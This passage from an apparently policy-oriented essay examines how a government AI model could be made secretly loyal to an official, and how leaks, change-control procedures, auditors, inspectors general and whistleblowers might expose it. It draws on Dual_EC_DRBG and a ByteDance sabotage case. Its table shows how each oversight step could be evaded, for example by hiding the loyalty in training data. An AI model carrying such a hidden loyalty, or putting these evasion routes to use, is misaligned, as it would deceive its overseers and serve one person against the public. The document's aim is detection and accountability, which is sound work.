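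The method uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together. At each step, the generator has a secret number, *s*. It uses *sQ* to produce its output and *sP* to produce its next secret number. If whoever chose the points made sure that *P* = *dQ* and kept *d*, they could multiply *sQ* by *d* to get *sP*, then predict everything the generator would produce next.

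In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, pointed this out at a conference. They said that somebody could have *d*, but didn't claim that anyone did. The standard didn't explain where the points had come from, and the method was slow, so other experts wondered why anyone would want to use it.

These outsiders identified the possible backdoor in about a year, without leaked information. But they could not prove that it was deliberate, and NIST kept the method in its standard. In September 2013, the *New York Times* reported that NSA memos leaked by Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST then advised against using the method and later withdrew it. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made the method the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly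 weakening the product.

The suspicion therefore lasted six years before Snowden, whose main concern was mass surveillance, provided stronger evidence. If he had stayed silent, experts might still be arguing about whether the flaw was deliberate. Proof of a model's secret loyalty might also come out in a leak about something else.

In 2015, Juniper Networks disclosed that somebody had tampered with its firewalls, which used a version of Dual_EC_DRBG. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced the point *Q*, apparently to take over the algorithm's backdoor. A principal who hides a loyalty in a government's model similarly risks that a foreign spy will find and use it.

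Skeptics should be careful with this example, because the method was public and anyone could study it. Only people inside a classified program could study a classified model this way. They would be fewer, would answer to the controllers, and could not present their findings at a conference.

### What a leaker could take

Unlike most government secrets, a model can be copied and tested. When Snowden revealed PRISM, readers had to rely on his documents and officials' admissions because they couldn't examine the program themselves. If an employee leaked a model's weights, anyone with enough computers could question the model as often as they liked, and the controllers could not stop them or change the result.

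The leaker could also tell these outsiders whom to suspect, which would help a lot because Lamerton and Roger's auditors found nothing when they didn't know the principal. An analyst who had watched the model shield one official in contract reviews could give them a good guess at both the principal and the activation condition. If the outsiders also had the supplier's original model, they could compare it with the leaked one.

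Officials might claim that the leaker had tampered with the copy. A digital fingerprint taken before the leak could show whether this was true, if somebody outside the controllers' reach had kept one.

But taking a model is harder than taking a few slides. The weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, and a classified network is designed to stop anyone from removing that much data. An employee with a conscience might also hesitate, because publishing a military model would give it to every foreign government, and she would be causing that certain harm to test a suspicion. Even if she leaked it, outsiders might test the model for months and find nothing if the loyalty activated only with a password.

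A few conversations would be much easier to leak, but they would prove much less. Anyone can fake a transcript, and a real one might only show that the model made a mistake. Unlike Grok's users, people outside a classified program couldn't check the answers by repeating the questions.

A secret loyalty might not leave any documents to leak. PRISM had slides because the NSA had to explain it to the staff who used it, and the CIA wrote a history of Crypto AG because the operation had lasted for decades and involved several agencies. Four people who install a loyalty don't need a budget line, a training course or a history. A smaller group has fewer people who might talk and fewer documents they could leak.

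The controllers would probably still leave some records, such as training data, a log of who changed the weights, or a written instruction to an AI system that did the work. An administrator who found and copied that instruction would have evidence close to the slides Snowden leaked. Without that evidence, even an accomplice who confessed could offer the public only his word, and the controllers could replace the model before anyone could check it.

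## Whether government procedure would expose it or protect it

Official procedure creates the logs and approvals that a leaker might copy. Skeptics expect someone who handles these records to question something in them, but the controllers run much of the procedure themselves.

### One update, step by step

Suppose an agency wants its model to use a new database of contractors' past work. The update requires a short round of fine-tuning, which the program's director decides to use to make the model loyal to him. An update like this is realistic because US defense data has reportedly already been used in post-training, according to *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a 2026 policy memo from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

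Federal agencies take many of their security rules from a NIST catalog, and rules for classified systems draw on it too. For systems whose failure would do at least moderate harm, the standard selection includes formal control of changes and separation of duties, which means that no one person should control a whole process. The catalog also has a rule that two people must approve a change, but it is optional.

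The table follows the update through a typical program.

| Step | Record it leaves | Who normally sees it | How the director could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A description of the change and the reason for it | Engineers and the board that reviews changes | Describe the database and leave out the loyalty |
| Approval | Signatures and an assessment of the risks | The board and a security officer | Appoint the board's members, or call the change urgent |
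| Code review | Comments and a history of edits | A second engineer | Put the loyalty in the data, which the review may not cover |
| Training run | Computer logs, the dataset and the new weights | Staff who run the machines | Restrict access to the logs |
| Test | Results, and the version of the model tested | Testers | Choose the tests, or change the model afterward |
| Authorization to operate | A signed decision to accept the risk | A senior official and security staff | Call the update too small to need a new decision |

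At the first two steps, the database is real, the staff want the update, and the board can approve it in good faith, so the director doesn't have to forge anything.

Code review could miss a secret loyalty introduced through the training data. A second engineer could read every line of the training program and find nothing wrong, because the program works the same way whatever data it receives. The catalog's rules on changes can also cover datasets and weight files, since both are parts of the system. But NIST wrote those rules with ordinary software in mind, where a reviewer can usually tell from the text what a change will do.

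The training run leaves the most evidence, including who started it, how long it took and which data it used. Anyone who compared the logs with the approved request would notice an extra run over a weekend, but someone has to be assigned to make that comparison. Testing only helps if the agency deploys the same file that the testers examined.

At the last step, a senior official reads the security assessment and formally accepts the risk of running the system by granting an authorization to operate. The official can refuse or demand more tests, but an authorization covers a whole system and often lasts for years. A significant change may require a new authorization, but a routine one usually doesn't, and someone has to decide which changes are significant. If the program treats every round of fine-tuning as routine maintenance, the model might never go through this step again.

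Rules for military AI wouldn't necessarily expose a secretly loyal model. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires senior officials to review such weapons and testers to recheck them after changes. But it lets the deputy secretary waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and it doesn't apply to a model that compares contractors' bids.

### How many people would have to miss it

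Suppose one person handles each of the six steps, and each has a 20 percent chance of asking a question that uncovers the loyalty. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them uncovers it is about 74 percent (1 − 0.8^6). If the director picked three of them because they don't ask questions, the chance drops to 49 percent. If all six sign whatever reaches them and have only a 2 percent chance each, the chance is 11 percent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that adding steps helps much less than staffing each step with curious people whom the director didn't choose.

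Skeptics can reasonably say that large governments have many people who might expose a secretly loyal model. A second agency that uses the model can run its own tests, and rivalry may give it a reason to look for faults. Slow approvals also help, because the official who first handled a request may leave during the four months it takes, and the replacement may want an explanation. After Snowden's leaks, the NSA said it would require two people for some of its system administrators' work. A similar rule for handling the model's weights would force an engineer working for the director to recruit or fool a partner.

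Such rules work only if the computers enforce them. 星島頭條's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes a Beijing company that told a department three times to move its files off a group of servers, and said the department would then lose access. About a month later, an engineer's old password still worked. He used an administrator's powers to delete 89 terabytes of another department's files before maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison.

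### The ByteDance sabotage

A better-known case, at TikTok's owner ByteDance in 2024, gives some idea of how colleagues trace tampering. The people involved disagree about how much damage an intern did. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports on a document by people from the affected projects, three of whom signed it with their real names. They claim he disrupted two research projects over four months, including one to train the video-generation model Goku.

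According to the document, training runs kept going wrong from May to July in ways that were hard to reproduce. The engineers could not tell whether the hardware, data, settings or code was at fault. A specialist team at the company also failed to find the cause at first, according to TechNode (2024).

On July 30, someone happened to notice strange edits to the code that loads training data on one machine. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and the intern had used it. The next day, colleagues found what looked like a set of sabotage programs in the intern's personal directory.

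The intern admits interfering with a colleague's experiments. He says he did it by hand about five times over roughly ten days because he objected to how that colleague treated others. ByteDance fired him in August 2024. The company said that rumors of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were "seriously exaggerated" and that its commercial projects and large models were unaffected (Rogelberg 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*). A court rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan in damages but ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026.

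The logs give skeptics some support, since they pointed to one person almost as soon as somebody had a reason to check them. But by the colleagues' account, finding that reason took months of failed experiments and a lucky discovery. The intern also attended the meetings where colleagues tried to work out what was wrong. Anonymous testimony translated in ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs* alleges that he adapted his attacks to the ideas he heard there. The director of a government program would be entitled to attend such meetings and could tell the engineers to stop looking.

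The named colleagues also accuse the intern of something closer to a secret loyalty. He was in charge of an image-generation project that used more than a thousand graphics chips, and he set up what he said was its model for the team to try. His colleagues say it was PixArt, a model anyone can download. They say he also had the system add the word "City" to every request, so that nobody could discover the switch by giving it and PixArt the same prompt. They worked this out only in a later review. When 凤凰网 published its article, neither he nor ByteDance had responded to the new claims.

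If the accusation is true, a team of specialists used the wrong model without noticing because its pictures were good. The broken training runs had led to weeks of investigation, but people have little reason to investigate a model that seems to work. A well-made secret loyalty would not crash experiments either, so the director's colleagues might never check the login records. However, the evidence here is one disputed claim about a team that had no reason to suspect a switch.

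### When the controllers also run the checks

The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the US government has a conflict of interest. Its agencies have good reasons to look for a model that favors its developer or a foreign state, but much less reason to look for one that favors the executive branch. Every institution currently able to evaluate the most advanced models belongs to that branch, and the results are classified.

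The companies that build the models also depend on the executive branch. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them worth up to $200 million each. The Commerce Department controls export licenses for chips, other agencies enforce antitrust law, and security authorizations determine which products the government can buy. The Foundation thinks a company might therefore give officials the kind of model it expects them to like, without being asked. If it did this deliberately and told nobody, the model could be secretly loyal to those officials.

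The Foundation cites as a precedent the Biden White House's pressure on social media companies to remove posts during the pandemic. Two lower courts thought this was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

The argument is strongest when the model is secretly loyal to the president. An agency chief who makes a model loyal to himself threatens other officials in the same branch, including his superiors, who would want to know. If the model is loyal to the president, fewer people in the executive branch have both the motive and the authority to investigate.

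Secrecy rules can make a secret loyalty even harder to expose. A director could call the test results sensitive, restrict them to a few people, and then decide who may look into complaints. A 2009 executive order forbids officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but people can't object to the classification of information they haven't seen.

The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch, either in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, or in a new body with similar independence. The evaluator would have a legal right to test the models that government offices use. It would report to Congress and publish what it could. The Foundation also wants independent researchers to start testing commercial models now, because officials would find it harder to shut out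 evaluators once such testing was normal.

The paper expects some companies to welcome evaluation, since a company under pressure to insert a backdoor could truthfully reply that the evaluator would detect it. That is too optimistic about detection, given how often auditors have missed hidden behaviors in experiments. An evaluator would also need the classified version of the model, including the government's last changes.

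A single national project would make the conflict of interest worse, because it would leave fewer independent experts to expose a secret loyalty. Its founders could build in checks and balances, but Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that later leaders could remove them more easily than they could get rid of competing companies. Forethought calls the paper a rough research note and is very uncertain whether centralizing would be good or bad overall.

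### Insider rules that leave out the model

Governments already have programs to catch insiders who misuse their access. Apollo Research found that most of the rules behind these programs cover only people. Section 951 of the 2017 defense authorization act and the Pentagon's main instruction on insider threats refer to "a person", and the security manual for contractors defines insiders as personnel. An agency must vet an analyst and monitor her work on a classified network, but these rules might not require it to do the same for a model that reads the same files.

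Apollo Research is mostly concerned with models that develop bad goals by accident, but its proposals would also apply to secretly loyal ones. It wants agencies to test each model in the job it will do, monitor it throughout its use, and specify in advance which behavior would lead them to revoke its access.

This gap doesn't exempt the director, because the rules already cover him and his engineers. But monitoring could also hurt the staff who suspect him. An analyst who runs a hundred invented bids through the model to see which bidders it favors might look like an insider threat herself, especially if the office that reviews the resulting alert reports to the director.

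Other parts of the government already test AI, including the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center and the Pentagon's chief AI office. Performance tests check whether a system works as specified, and cybersecurity tests check whether an outsider has broken in. Graves (2026) argues in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* that neither fully addresses whether a model with legitimate access is still trustworthy.

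Graves wants counterintelligence officers to recheck models regularly, including after changes to their training, much as agencies reinvestigate cleared staff. Officers would also track which datasets a model had used and which reports it had helped write. If the model later proved disloyal, the agency would know which of its own past judgments to reconsider. The same records could help investigators see who had benefited from the disloyalty.

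She also describes how badly such checks have sometimes worked on people. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow for more than two decades while working in FBI counterintelligence, and the FBI identified him only after getting evidence from a Russian source. Aldrich Ames passed polygraph tests at the CIA while spending far more than he earned, though his finances later helped investigators identify him. Both men understood the system meant to catch them, as the director of an AI program would.

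Graves would place the new officers inside the agency that uses the model rather than at the company that built it. This would give them access to classified work, but in the example here it might also make the director their boss.

### Safeguards for a centralized project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes rules in case the US government takes over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive work. A board of technical experts would have the legal power to stop the project. Before each major stage, the developers would have to convince a supermajority of the board that going ahead was safe. The board would vote before and after pre-training, before staff used the model internally, and whenever the model gained access to new systems or data.

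The board could be patterned on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. If a five-member AI board with the same party limit needed four votes to approve a model, at least one vote would have to come from outside the largest party.

An internal audit team, possibly under a special inspector general like the one who oversaw reconstruction spending in Afghanistan, would check whether the project followed its own rules. A separate team would estimate the risks. Any member of the technical staff could briefly halt a training run, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.

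Hastings-Woodhouse designed these procedures mainly to prevent accidents and misuse, and puts the concentration of power outside the report's scope. Some of them would still hinder a disloyal director. The board votes after post-training and before internal use, so he would have to get the loyalty past the board or add it afterward, when he would no longer have a routine reason to change the weights. But the board's independence won't help much if it sees only evidence that the director's own teams prepared, so it would need its own testers and its own copy of the weights.

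### What a cleared employee could lawfully do

Suppose an analyst notices that the updated model keeps favoring one contractor, and she has heard that the director is close to the contractor's owner. She could tell her supervisor, but he may work under the director.

Some agencies have a dissent channel, which lets staff challenge a decision without going through their own managers. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends copying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's channel, where a panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews each case. The employee can appeal, and in the proposed AGI project she could stay anonymous by having a representative speak for her. Anonymity would be hard to keep in a program where only thirty people can see the training records, because few people could have written a complaint that quoted them.

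She could also go to the agency's inspector general. A 1978 law lets this internal watchdog get agency records, issue subpoenas and take complaints from staff. This is probably her best option, because the inspector general can examine logs that she has no need-to-know for. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that these offices have enough technical expertise to audit advanced AI, but comparing login records with an approved request requires little expertise.

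Inspectors general aren't fully independent. The Inspector General Act of 1978 lets the defense secretary block some investigations on national security grounds, although the secretary must explain this to Congress. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate them. An analyst who suspected that a model was secretly loyal to the president might worry that the inspector general could be fired for investigating.

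Staff could also take their concerns to Congress. A 1998 law lets intelligence agency employees bring an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019, the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld a complaint about Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general told the committees that the complaint existed, and they received it after a public dispute. Blocking a complaint may therefore draw more attention to it than forwarding it would.

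The law protects federal employees from retaliation for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing, and intelligence staff have separate protections. A 2013 law extended similar protection to contractors as a pilot, which Congress made permanent in 2016. Protected reports include those about "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Hastings-Woodhouse worries that such a danger is hard to prove for AI because experts disagree about the risks. She mentions a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

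A secret loyalty probably fits better under abuse of authority, another protected category. Reporting it as a crime might be harder, because installing one may not itself be illegal. The US Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower cases, has called even the protection for using a dissent channel "untested".

Legal protection does not remove the personal risk of reporting a problem. ChinaTalk quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who says he got a formal warning after sending board members a memo about the company's weak security. He says OpenAI later cited the memo as a major reason for firing him, though this is only his account. A cleared employee could also lose her clearance, and with it most of the jobs she is qualified for.

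The analyst can't lawfully give classified evidence to a reporter, even if the abuse is real. In May 2025, senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to protect people who report dangers or lawbreaking at AI companies. The rules and the people who enforce them keep changing, so the analyst would need current advice from a lawyer who is allowed to hear the details.

A staff member doesn't have to prove that the model is secretly loyal before she reports it. She can use an approved system to record the dates, files and model version, and to describe the pattern without guessing at the cause. She should also ask the inspector general to secure copies of the weights, training data and logs before telling the program about the complaint, because the director could replace the model the day the program finds out.
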